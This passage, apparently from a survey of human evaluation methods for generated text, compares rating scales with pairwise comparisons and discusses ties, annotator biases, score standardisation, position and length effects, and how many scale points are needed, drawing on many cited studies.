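However, the summaries were similar in different ways in the two tasks. In the repetition task, most summaries were flawless and a minority were clearly bad, so the systems' average ratings ranged from 4.88 to 6.14. Ratings captured these differences well because a system's average fell each time it repeated itself. In the accuracy task, the averages were almost identical, but annotators could see small differences between summaries when they had to look for them.

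| How the texts differ | Ratings | Comparisons without ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | Reliable | Reliable, sometimes more so | Coherence; accuracy on XSum |
| Slightly | Many equal scores hide the differences | Bring out the differences | Accuracy on CNN/DM |
| Mostly not at all, with some failures | Record the failures | Add random choices | Repetitiveness |

The 2018 translation study fits the first row. Kreutzer and colleagues picked pairs of similar length but different quality, and people agreed with each other about as much when rating as when comparing.

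The word study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad also fits. Their words and phrases ranged from very negative to very positive, and split-half reliability was high for both methods, at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations, although each one required reading four terms. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and only 0.17 for ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad attribute this wider gap to the complexity of the phrases. Another explanation, based on the formula above, is that a group of mildly positive phrases covers only a small part of the scale, so V is small.

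Agreement on comparisons can be high because the pairs are easy to judge. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, two annotators made the same choice 95% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, but many of the comparisons were between a very good caption and a very bad one.

None of these studies deliberately varied only the share of equal texts, so the explanation in the table was made after the fact. The translators' results fit it poorly, because their systems differed only slightly, yet choosing the better translation brought little gain in agreement. Perhaps this was because the translators could call two translations equal, while raters in the other studies in the last two rows could not.

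### How many pairs are ties

Annotators often judge two texts equally good. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), eight sets of responses each covered 12 pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators marked 39 of the 96 pairs (41%) as equally good.

Suppose two annotators never make a mistake, 41% of pairs really are ties, and both annotators must pick a winner anyway. They agree on every pair with a real difference and, by luck, on half of the ties, so they agree on about 80% of all pairs. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so their chance-corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or about 0.6. A researcher might blame the annotators for that score, though no annotators could do better on this task.

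If people can declare ties, agreement can be higher. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators judged 100 pairs, choosing either side or one of two kinds of tie. They used the tie labels for 41% to 53% of the pairs, yet agreement corrected for chance was 0.71, and all three gave the same label to 70 pairs. Their question was easier to settle than most because it had a checkable answer and they followed a fixed procedure, so the result doesn't show that people would agree as well about which story is better.

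A tie button has its own problems. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts judged the beauty of images, and the share of ties ranged from zero for some to 26% for others. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. They presumably declared some ties because they couldn't decide or didn't want to. In the Nvidia dataset, a tie button might likewise have hidden the preferences that annotators had between responses with equal ratings.

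Many researchers discard ties before they calculate agreement, which raises the figure. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people gave the same verdict on 63% of pairs when ties counted and on 81% when they didn't. Part of this rise is automatic, because people match by chance a third of the time with three equally common labels and half the time with two. Agreement corrected for chance still rises from about 0.45 to about 0.62, and the remaining gain comes from removing the hardest pairs.

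Discarding ties also reduces the evidence. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that it takes about 2.63/δ² judgements to detect a real preference nine times in ten, where δ is the distance between a system's win rate and 50%. A system that wins 56% of the time has a δ of 0.06 and needs about 730 judgements. Ties don't count towards this total, so if 41% of comparisons end in a tie, the study needs over 1,200 comparisons. Ties are more frequent when two systems are close, which is when a study needs the most judgements.

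In Lee's analysis of public votes between chat models, 17.6% of the pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had a win rate within 10 percentage points of 50%. A study with a few hundred judgements may find no significant difference between two such models even when one is better.

### Counting one person's taste a hundred times

Some of the evidence for comparisons comes from counts of significant differences, such as the 34 out of 55 in the weather experiment. These counts depend on the statistical test as well as the method of judging. Standard tests don't account for one annotator usually judging many texts from the same system.

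Suppose systems P and Q are equally good for readers in general, but individual readers favour one or the other, typically by 0.3 points. Three annotators each score both systems on 100 articles, which gives 300 score differences that also vary by 1.5 points for other reasons. A standard test estimates the error in the average difference at 0.09 points. The real error is about 0.19, because the preferences of only three people don't cancel out, however many articles they read. The test will find a "significant" difference in about 37% of such studies, although it should do so in only 5%. With sixty annotators who read five articles each, there are still 300 differences, but the false alarm rate falls to about 7%.

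Steen and Markert got similar results when they simulated studies with a model fitted to their real ratings. They made all the systems equally good and used 100 articles with three judgements per summary. With only three annotators, standard tests falsely found a difference in about 40% of the simulated studies, which is the eight-fold increase mentioned earlier. With sixty annotators, the false positive rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. It was correct only when each annotator judged a single article and the researchers averaged the judgements for each article.

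Most published studies are closer to the bad case. Of the 58 summarisation papers that Steen and Markert surveyed, 19 used one to five annotators, and 32 didn't report how many they used. Belz and Kow's F ratios also come from a test that treats every judgement as independent, so some of the significant differences they found with either method may be false.

Comparisons remove the effect of an annotator's generosity, but not the effect of their other preferences. An annotator who likes short sentences will keep choosing the system that writes them. Steen and Markert recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates each annotator's leanings. Alternatively, researchers can average the judgements within separate groups of annotators and articles, and then test the averages.

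They also found that when the aim is to rank systems, a study with a fixed number of judgements detects differences better if each annotator reads different articles than if several annotators judge the same summary. But then no two people judge the same text, so the researcher can't calculate agreement. A design that produces a good figure for agreement may therefore be worse at finding the best system.

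### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had no list of correct answers, so they argued that if repeated studies give similar scores, those scores can be trusted to capture the true sentiment. This is reasonable for sentiment, because a phrase's sentiment is just how speakers perceive it. If nearly all English speakers find "nothing wrong" mildly positive, then it is mildly positive.

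The argument doesn't apply to factual accuracy, because annotators may all miss the same error. Tang and colleagues compared their workers' answers with one another, not with a careful check of each summary against its source. Their study therefore shows that best-worst scaling gave more repeatable results on CNN/DM, but not that the results were more often correct.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show how easily people overlook a condition they have just read. In another part of their study, annotators played a user who had asked a chatbot an ambiguous question. They read what the user had meant, then the conversation, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. A language model playing the same user rejected 18 of 89 answers, but people accepted 10 of those. The model was sometimes too strict, but in six cases the answer it rejected looked satisfactory but conflicted with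 what the user had meant.

If several annotators had accepted the same six answers, they would have agreed perfectly. Showing them two answers side by side would have helped only if one had got the condition right.

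## Which biases each method brings

Supporters of comparison also expect it to remove the effect of individual annotators' biases. Belz and Kow tested this in all three of their experiments by checking whether results differed between evaluators. The table gives the F ratio for these differences, and a value near 1 means that the evaluators' averages hardly differed.

| Texts | Quality | Ratings | Preferences |
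|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | Clarity | 4.0 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia introductions | Fluency | 0.6 (not significant) | 4.1 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 4.8 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Weather forecasts | Fluency | 4.8 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Phrases about pictures | Clarity | 13.1 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Phrases about pictures | Fluency | 17.5 | 1.6 (weakly significant) |

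Ratings showed an evaluator effect in five of the six cases. Comparing removed it in four and nearly removed it in the fifth. In the sixth case, the fluency of the Wikipedia texts, the effect appeared only when people compared. Those evaluators always compared a system's text with the human original, so anyone who habitually pushed the slider further towards the original would have had a different average from the rest.

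The test also understates bias in comparisons because it uses only averages. When a study pairs every system with every other, an evaluator's preferences for each side can cancel out. An evaluator who always chose the shorter text might average close to zero and seem unbiased.

Comparing therefore helps with habits in using a scale, but an annotator's tastes remain, as noted earlier.

### Habits in using a scale

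Suppose three annotators rate the four answers about autumn leaves from 1 to 7. All three annotators think A is best, C is worst, and B and D are equally good.

| Output | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator | Cautious annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The lenient annotator gives every answer two points more than the strict one. If the lenient annotator had scored only C and the strict one only B, both answers would have received a 3, although both annotators think B is better. The cautious annotator avoids the ends of the scale, so the gap between the best and worst answers shrinks from 4 points to 2. Belz and Kow also mention positive skew (giving too many favourable scores) and acquiescence (tending to agree with whatever the question proposes).

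People may also use only part of the scale. Tang and colleagues measured this by dividing the range that two annotators shared by the full range they used between them. For example, if one annotator uses 1 to 4 and the other 3 to 5, they share one step out of four, or 0.25. The average was 0.88 for the XSum summaries and 0.67 for the CNN/DM summaries, which were more alike in accuracy. Tang and colleagues suggest that people use more of the scale when they rate a mixture of good and bad texts.

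Training doesn't remove differences between raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators trained in error marking judged about equal amounts of text from each system. Their average scores still differed from the group's mean by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English. One translator also marked fewer accuracy errors but more awkward style than the others, while another hardly used the style category.

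The same person's standard can also change over time. Tang and colleagues asked 43 workers to repeat 860 judgements a week later, without warning them beforehand. Ratings on the 5-point scale changed by 0.92 on average, compared with an expected difference of 1.6 between two scores chosen at random. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they re-rated an item after a short interval. Scores near the middle of a scale tend to be less stable than those at the ends.

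Some of this change comes from the texts an annotator has just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed less subjective than it otherwise would have. The opposite can happen within a document. WMT plants damaged sentences among the translations to check that annotators are paying attention. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that the unchanged sentences that followed received slightly lower scores than they did in the original document. The lower scores may not be a mistake, since a good sentence can fit badly after a nonsensical one.

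A rater's impression of one quality can also affect their ratings of others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for it by sometimes showing crowd workers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate. Workers had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, yet they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped answers, though not more repetition.

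### Standardising scores, and when it fails

Researchers usually correct for differences in scale use by subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by that annotator's standard deviation, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with their translation ratings. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.63 for the lenient and strict annotators and 0.82 for the cautious one. After the correction, all three annotators have the same scores, with output A at 1.2, B and D at 0, and C at −1.2.

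Standardising can change a study's conclusions. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), raw and standardised scores gave different rankings of the translation systems. Standardising also ignores which texts belong together, such as answers to the same question. *ELQA* (2022), where raters scored five answers to each question, notes that standardised scores don't directly measure how a rater ranked the answers to a particular question.

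A more serious problem arises when annotators see different texts. Suppose two people have the same standards, but one receives four good texts and the other four weak ones.

| Batch | Scores | Mean | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good texts | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | −1.2, 0, 0, 1.2 |
| Weak texts | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | −1.2, 0, 0, 1.2 |

Standardising each annotator's ratings assumes that annotators' averages differ only because they use the scale differently. If one annotator was given better texts than another, standardising removes that real difference in quality, and a text that scored 3 can rank above a better one that scored 5.

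Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed that removing one system from an evaluation can change how standardised scores order the others. Knowles recalculated WMT's rankings from 2018 to 2020, which were based on standardised scores, as if the lowest-placed system had never taken part. If standardising corrected only for differences between annotators, the other systems would have stayed in the same order. The order changed in 4 of 21 rankings where annotators had judged isolated sentences, and in 18 of 25 where they had judged sentences within whole documents.

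The difference comes from how WMT filled the batches. A batch of 100 isolated sentences contained work from almost every system, but a batch of whole documents had room for only some of them. A system that happened to share its batches with weak rivals therefore gained. Many of the changes were swaps between nearly level systems, but some were more important. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English contest, one system was significantly better than all the others. When Knowles artificially lowered the scores of the human translations in the data, that system lost first place, although its own raw scores hadn't changed.

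Researchers can separate strict annotators from weak texts by having everyone score the same calibration texts, since any differences in those scores must come from the annotators. WMT did this in 2022, and Knowles and Lo found that people used the 0 to 100 scale very differently even for identical translations. Researchers can then use the calibration scores to adjust each annotator's other scores, but Knowles warns that people may behave differently when the later texts are better or worse than the calibration texts.

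A many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the texts and the strictness of the annotators together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to people's ratings of summaries. If P(c) is the probability of a rating c, then

ln(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ the annotator's strictness, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. If θ is 1 and both difficulties are 0, an annotator with a strictness of −0.5 will choose c + 1 over c 82% of the time, while one with a strictness of 0.5 will do so 62% of the time.

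The model can separate an annotator's strictness from the quality of a batch of texts if the annotators have enough texts in common. This version assumes that the steps between ratings are the same for every annotator, so it doesn't describe the cautious annotator well. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), common versions also assume that the order of the texts doesn't affect an annotator's strictness.

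### Position and neighbours on the screen

Comparisons don't need standardising, but the way the texts appear together can affect the choice. Elangovan and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on whatever they see first. The evidence for this in judgements of text is mixed. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examines human judgements in which people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Three language models that judged the responses all favoured the second one, one of them more than 60% of the time. Yet human voters favoured the left side in Arena's ordinary chats that turned into contests. Perhaps people who hadn't asked for a comparison read the second answer less carefully.

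Even if annotators pick the left answer 50% of the time overall, some may favour the left and others the right. Random order prevents either habit from helping a particular system, but the habit still adds noise. Suppose a fifth of annotators always pick the left answer, and 60% of the rest prefer system P to Q. With random order, P wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%, of comparisons. P still wins, but by Lee's formula the study needs about 410 judgements to detect the preference instead of 260.

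The quality of the neighbouring texts also matters. Knowles recalls that in WMT's old rankings a system lost more often if annotators frequently compared it with the human translation, and benefited from comparison with a poor system. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the strength of each opponent, but not for the contrast between neighbouring texts, which worried Thurstone.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, measured this effect with professional translators who judged ten English-to-Japanese systems, one of them a human translator. They saw one to four translations at a time in the contrastive display described earlier. Position on the screen made very little difference. Showing a stronger translation next to a text lowered that text's score by about 0.5 points out of 100 on average.

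Zouhar and colleagues call this bias negligible, and it is much smaller than most gaps between systems. But when annotators saw three translations at once, the top two systems averaged 83.2 and 82.6, a gap about as large as the bias. Choosing the neighbours at random spreads the effect across all systems, which makes the ranking fair on average, though not in every small study.

Translations shown on the same screen also received more similar scores. When annotators saw three at a time, scores differed by 12.9 points on average within a screen and by 17.8 across screens. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of consistency. It could also mean that annotators score neighbouring texts too similarly, which would hide real differences.

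Seeing several translations together may also have helped the human translator, who ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. But the average scores for third to fifth place were only a point apart when annotators saw one at a time, so chance may partly explain the change.

### Length, lists and tone

Longer answers often win comparisons, but this may be because they contain more useful information, not because people prefer length itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the style and keep the content the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for wordiness, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote an answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so the main difference between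 them was the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

These features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices, averaging −0.12, and flattering answers won about half the time. Lists seem to be an exception. Reward models strongly favoured lists and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so people must usually have preferred the list too.

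Ordinary preference data doesn't separate style from content. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained a lot of jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

A win rate of 65.5% corresponds to about 111 points on Arena's scale, more than twice the gap between the first and fifth models in the earlier table. Part of that advantage may come from better models writing more lists, rather than from the list itself. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell how much of a model's lead comes from its formatting.

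Length also affects ratings. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers gave higher scores to longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive.

Whether a preference for style is a bias depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), readers who didn't know that a language model had written some of the fact-checking articles preferred the model's articles for their clear organisation, direct presentation and calm tone, and found some of the human-written ones angry or accusatory. These are good reasons to prefer an article if the aim is to learn which one people would rather read, but they are poor evidence about which one is more accurate.

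### Confident mistakes

A confident tone biases evaluators more than padding does. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
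|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers got the order of the three tones exactly backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught only 9% of the errors in the assertive answers, against 57% in the cautious ones. They also reported repetition in only 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition doesn't require looking anything up, so the assertive tone seems to have made the workers less critical in general.

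The researchers knew what they were testing and don't claim that their own checks were strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. It doesn't explain why workers missed so many more errors in the confident answers. Complex language didn't lead workers to miss more errors. They reported similar error rates for simple and complex answers, although the complex ones contained somewhat fewer errors.

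The workers judged the answers in pairs, but seeing a second answer didn't keep them from overlooking errors. A comparison can only help if the annotator notices the error in one of the answers.

### What the question leads people to judge

Both methods often ask for a single verdict on overall quality, so the annotator has to weigh several qualities without saying how. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to check answers for ten types of error and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5, and calculated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and contradictions of the source had much smaller effects. A system that always gives an answer, even a false one, could therefore beat a more honest system.

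The same trade-off affects summaries. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an analysis of summaries from 2004 in which language quality had almost no correlation with how much of the source's meaning the summary covered, so a single score or preference cannot represent both.

Asking separate questions makes the trade-offs visible, but it also changes how workers rate overall quality. In the same study by Hosking and colleagues, workers who checked answers for errors gave overall ratings that followed the listed errors more closely than those of workers who had never seen the list. This difference reversed the order of the top two systems.

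| System | Rating by people who had not seen the error list | Rating by people who had just checked for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |

Falcon's answers had more problems with relevance, formatting and consistency with the request, so it makes sense that it lost ground when people looked for such problems. The first gap is tiny, so the reversal may be partly chance. Neither column is the correct one, since the left is closer to a casual reader's impression and the right to a careful checker's verdict.

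The wording of a question can also affect ratings. According to Knowles and Lo, WMT used two sets of instructions in 2018. Some annotators rated how much they agreed that a translation adequately expressed the meaning of a reference text, while others rated how accurately it conveyed that meaning. People who tend to agree with statements may give higher scores under the first wording.

Unclear criteria cause disagreement even on simple tasks. Elangovan and colleagues give the example "Is there a dog in this image?" Annotators may wonder whether a toy dog counts, or a wolf, or a dog that is only partly visible. Similarly, they may doubt whether a summary is "accurate" if it contains no false statement but omits the main point. Comparing two summaries instead of rating each one doesn't settle what "accurate" means. Elangovan and colleagues describe a procedure in which some workers look for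 ambiguous cases and others label a few of them as examples for the instructions before the main annotation begins.

### What the remedies cure and what they leave

| Remedy | What it cures | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | A steady advantage for one position or neighbour | Extra noise |
| Repeating pairs with the sides swapped | Uncertainty about which choices depended on position | Bias towards style; annotators may remember their first choice |
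| Standardising scores | Leniency and narrow use of the scale | Drift; batches of different quality |
| Calibration texts | Confusion between strict annotators and weak texts | Changes in behaviour after calibration |
| Descriptions of scale points | Some disagreement about what a score means | Errors that annotators don't notice |
| Pairs of similar length | Large differences in length | Smaller differences in length; other features of style |
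| A separate question for each criterion | Hidden trade-offs | The halo effect; influence on later questions |
| Checking facts one by one | Fluency that annotators mistake for truth | Qualities of the whole text, such as coherence |

Showing an annotator the same pair twice, with the order swapped, identifies the judgements that position decided. If the annotator chooses the left text both times, the choice wasn't based on quality, and the researcher can count the pair as a tie. Repeating a pair doubles the number of judgements it needs, so a study may repeat only a sample to estimate how often position decides the choice.

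Descriptions of scale points act as anchors because they tie the numbers to something an annotator can check. Zouhar and colleagues told annotators that a score of 85 to 100 meant a translation needed little or no proofreading, and that 45 to 60 meant it was usable only after substantial revision. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The new version also added a tutorial and a scale with steps of 5 points, so the drop can't be attributed to the descriptions alone. Santhanam and Shaikh's experiment suggested that a reference text with a fixed value is a riskier anchor.

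Researchers can control for length by discarding pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this with pairs that people had already compared, using a maximum length ratio of 2, so a 200-word answer can still be paired with one of 400 words. A stricter limit would remove more of the bias, but also more of the data, and the remaining pairs would be less like the ones that users see.

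Alternatively, researchers can keep every pair and add terms for the bias to the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena does for the left side:

ln(odds that A beats B) = a − b + γ · (side) + λ · (difference in length)

Here "side" is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and the model estimates γ, λ and the systems' scores together from the votes. Correcting for position is uncontroversial because the side of the screen has nothing to do with quality. The length correction may also remove credit for useful detail, because the model can't separate a preference for extra words from a preference for extra information.

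Shuffling the outputs may not prevent bias if annotators can recognise the systems. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) shuffled the columns so that annotators wouldn't associate a position with a particular source of translations. The annotators reported that they could still sometimes identify a source, for example because it consistently left foreign names untranslated. Their opinion of that source from earlier pages could then influence their scores on later ones.

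## How many points a rating scale needs

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, report that five-point scales are the most common in studies of generated text, though scales of three, four, six and seven points are also frequent.

Any short scale gives some texts of unequal quality the same rating. If each point on a 5-point scale covers 20 points of a slider, texts that would score 82 and 99 on the slider both receive a 5. Nvidia's annotators often preferred one of two responses that they had rated equally.

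The loss is worst when most of the texts are good, because the ratings then crowd together at the top. In *Narrative-UFET* (2026), annotators rated machine-written narratives from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the averages ran from 3.56 to 4.80. An average of 4.80 means that at least 80% of the ratings were 5s, and a better system could gain at most 0.2 points. Agreement looked high, at 0.71 to 0.89 for five of the six qualities, on a measure the researchers chose because the scores were so lopsided. But annotators who give nearly everything a 4 or a 5 will agree with each other even if they can't tell a good narrative from an excellent one.

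### Steps of unequal width

The distance between neighbouring scores may also vary. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, describe people who move easily from a 3 to a 4 but keep the 5 for something exceptional. Suppose one such annotator would place texts rated 2, 3, 4 and 5 at 40, 50, 60 and 90 on a slider. System P always earns a 4, while system Q earns a 5 half of the time and a 2 the other half. P has the higher average rating, 4 against 3.5, but this annotator values Q's texts more on average, at 65 against 60 on the slider.

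Standardising the ratings doesn't even out unequal steps between scale points. It shifts and stretches the whole scale uniformly, so a step three times as wide as its neighbour stays three times as wide.

Most researchers assume equal steps anyway, as did 31 of the 38 papers on generated text mentioned earlier. Syiem and Velloso found the same habit in a sample of 94 human-computer interaction papers from a leading conference in 2024. Of the 527 statistical tests on ordinal data that they could classify, 319 assumed equal steps. Almost half of these, 154, were non-parametric tests, which many researchers choose because they make fewer assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, assumes equal steps because it subtracts paired scores before ranking the differences.

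### How an average can reverse a preference

Equal steps don't make averages safe either, as the earlier example of an annotator who rounds up to whole numbers showed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove this by treating each rating as the exact opinion u, here between 0 and 5, plus a bonus r, which is whatever the rounding added:

rating = u + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 1

Suppose every output of system X is worth 2.9, while half of system Y's outputs are worth 3.1 and the other half 2.1.

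| | Exact opinion | Bonus from rounding | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, every output | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Y, better half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Y, worse half | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| X, average | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Y, average | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

X is better by 0.3, but Y's average bonus is larger by 0.8, so Y wins by half a point. In general, the ratings reverse the true order whenever

(X's true lead) < (Y's average bonus) − (X's average bonus)

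The right side is always less than 1, so a lead of a full step is safe, but many real leads are smaller. Howcroft and Rieser estimated 12 differences between systems from existing evaluations, and nine were below three quarters of a step.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer, because the bias in the ratings doesn't shrink. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards that average ordinal scores.

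### Whether people round like that

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky chose the rounding-up rule because it gives every score an equal share of the range, but nobody has observed annotators rounding up. If annotators rounded to the nearest whole number, a 1 would cover everything from 0 to 1.5, three times as much as a 5. This would give the right result in the example above but the wrong one in a similar case. If X's outputs were all worth 3.4 and Y's were worth 3.6 and 2.6, X would average 3 and Y 3.5, although X is again better by 0.3.

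The example also makes a more doubtful assumption, that all of a system's outputs sit at the same place within a step. Real outputs vary, and so do their bonuses. If opinions of a system's outputs form a bell curve with a standard deviation of just half a step, well away from the ends of the scale, the average bonus stays within 0.003 of 0.5 wherever the curve is centred. Rounding could then reverse only a lead smaller than 0.005 points. Inconsistent ratings have the same effect as varied outputs, because an annotator who thinks a text is worth about 2.9 will sometimes give it a 4.

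The proof matters most where variety is low, as when ratings cluster at the top. Suppose X's outputs are all worth 4.05 and each gets a 5. Nine tenths of Y's outputs are worth 4.9 and also get a 5, but the rest are worth 3.9 and get a 4. Y's outputs are worth 4.8 on average, 0.75 points more than X's, yet X has the higher average rating, 5 to 4.9.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiment can't show how often rounding hides a preference. Ratings of GPT-3's stories recovered fewer of the expected preferences than stated probabilities did, but no group rated the stories with a slider, so rounding may not have been the cause.

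Sliders avoid the rounding but still assume that a system's value is the average value of its outputs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give offensive language as a case where this assumption fails. A company may refuse to release a chatbot that occasionally swears at customers, even if its answers are excellent on average.

### Agreeing on both ends of the scale

Whatever the number of points, averaging across annotators also requires that a given difference in scores mean the same thing for each of them. Suppose one annotator uses the whole slider and scores X 20 points above Y, while two others stay between 40 and 60 and each score Y 5 points above X. On average, X wins by 3.3 points. If the two cautious annotators had stretched their scores over the whole slider, their 5-point differences would have become 25, and Y would have won by 10.

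An annotator's rating scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit size, so matching two annotators' scales takes two fixed points. These are the best and worst possible texts. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that researchers can supply both for translation but not for stories.

Even in translation, the top point is uncertain. The human translator came only third or fifth among the ten English-to-Japanese systems described earlier, so the human translation doesn't mark the top of the scale.

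### Trying finer scales

Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared a 7-point scale, with a description for each point, against an unmarked slider that recorded values from 0 to 100. They used the wind forecasts and the phrases about pictures from their work on preferences. Eight linguistics students rated the phrases with each scale, and 22 university staff rated the forecasts. No one used both scales.

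| Texts and quality | Agreement (W), 7 points | Agreement (W), slider | Significant differences, 7 points | Significant differences, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, clarity | 0.60 | 0.47 | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Phrases, fluency | 0.64 | 0.68 | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50 | 0.49 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.53 | 0.48 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |

The slider separated slightly more pairs of systems than the 7-point scale did (73 versus 69), while the 7-point scale produced slightly more agreement in three of the four cases. Neither advantage is large enough to trust. When the same eight students repeated the slider experiment on the phrases, their agreement on clarity rose from 0.47 to 0.60, a change as large as the difference between the two scales.

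Belz and Kow also compared the ratings of the phrases with other people's success at picking out the right picture from each description. The correlation between a system's clarity score and people's success was 0.91 with seven points, and 0.87 and 0.93 in the two slider runs. The raters strongly preferred the slider. Someone whose opinion falls between two points on a short scale has to choose one, and the data don't record that the other would have been just as accurate.

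A slider and a 7-point scale also performed equally well in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), where crowd workers judged how positive or negative 100 Amazon reviews were. Each review received ten judgements with each method. The reliability of a single judgement was 0.74 for both methods, and both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. A third method, in which workers clicked on a blank line, is meant to avoid the bias that a slider's starting position may cause, but its reliability was only 0.64.

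The slider did better when Han and colleagues kept only one judgement per review and compared the results with a ranking built from repeated best-worst choices. This makes sense because a single 7-point rating can only sort texts into seven groups, while the average of ten such ratings can take 61 values. A finer scale is therefore most useful for training data, which often has one or two judgements per text. But the reviews range from delighted to furious, so the result may not apply to systems of nearly equal quality.

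Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students to score the same 150 items, including summaries and chatbot answers, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students' average scores had reliabilities of 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. Averaging over 12 people removes most of the noise, and the corresponding reliabilities for a single student are about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63.

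If reliability rose or fell steadily as the range widened, the 0 to 10 scale would fall between the other two. It came last only because of the six men, whose reliability was 0.84 on that scale and about 0.90 on the others. The six women's reliability was 0.93 on both of the shorter scales. With so few people, a couple of unusual annotators could produce that dip. The students could also use fractions on every scale, so a 3.7 out of 5 was as easy to give as a 74 out of 100. The study therefore shows that the range hardly matters when people can be as precise as they like, but it didn't test scales limited to whole numbers.

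People given 101 possible scores don't use them all equally. In *Cheap IR Evaluation* (Roitero, 2020), crowd workers used a 0 to 100 slider to judge how relevant 4,269 documents were to a search. Of their scores, 41% were either 0 or 100. Of the rest, 32% were multiples of ten, compared with the 9% expected from an even spread. Many of these workers used the slider more like an 11-point scale.

Roitero also checked whether the ends of the slider constrained workers, since a worker who gives one document 100 can't give a better one a higher score. In 31% of the cases where this could have happened, a worker repeated a 0 or a 100 within the same batch of eight documents. By comparing these scores with other workers' judgements, Roitero estimated that the limit actually constrained only about one judgement in ten. Most of the documents were irrelevant, so the repeated scores were mainly zeros.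 With a set of very good texts, workers would run into the upper limit instead.

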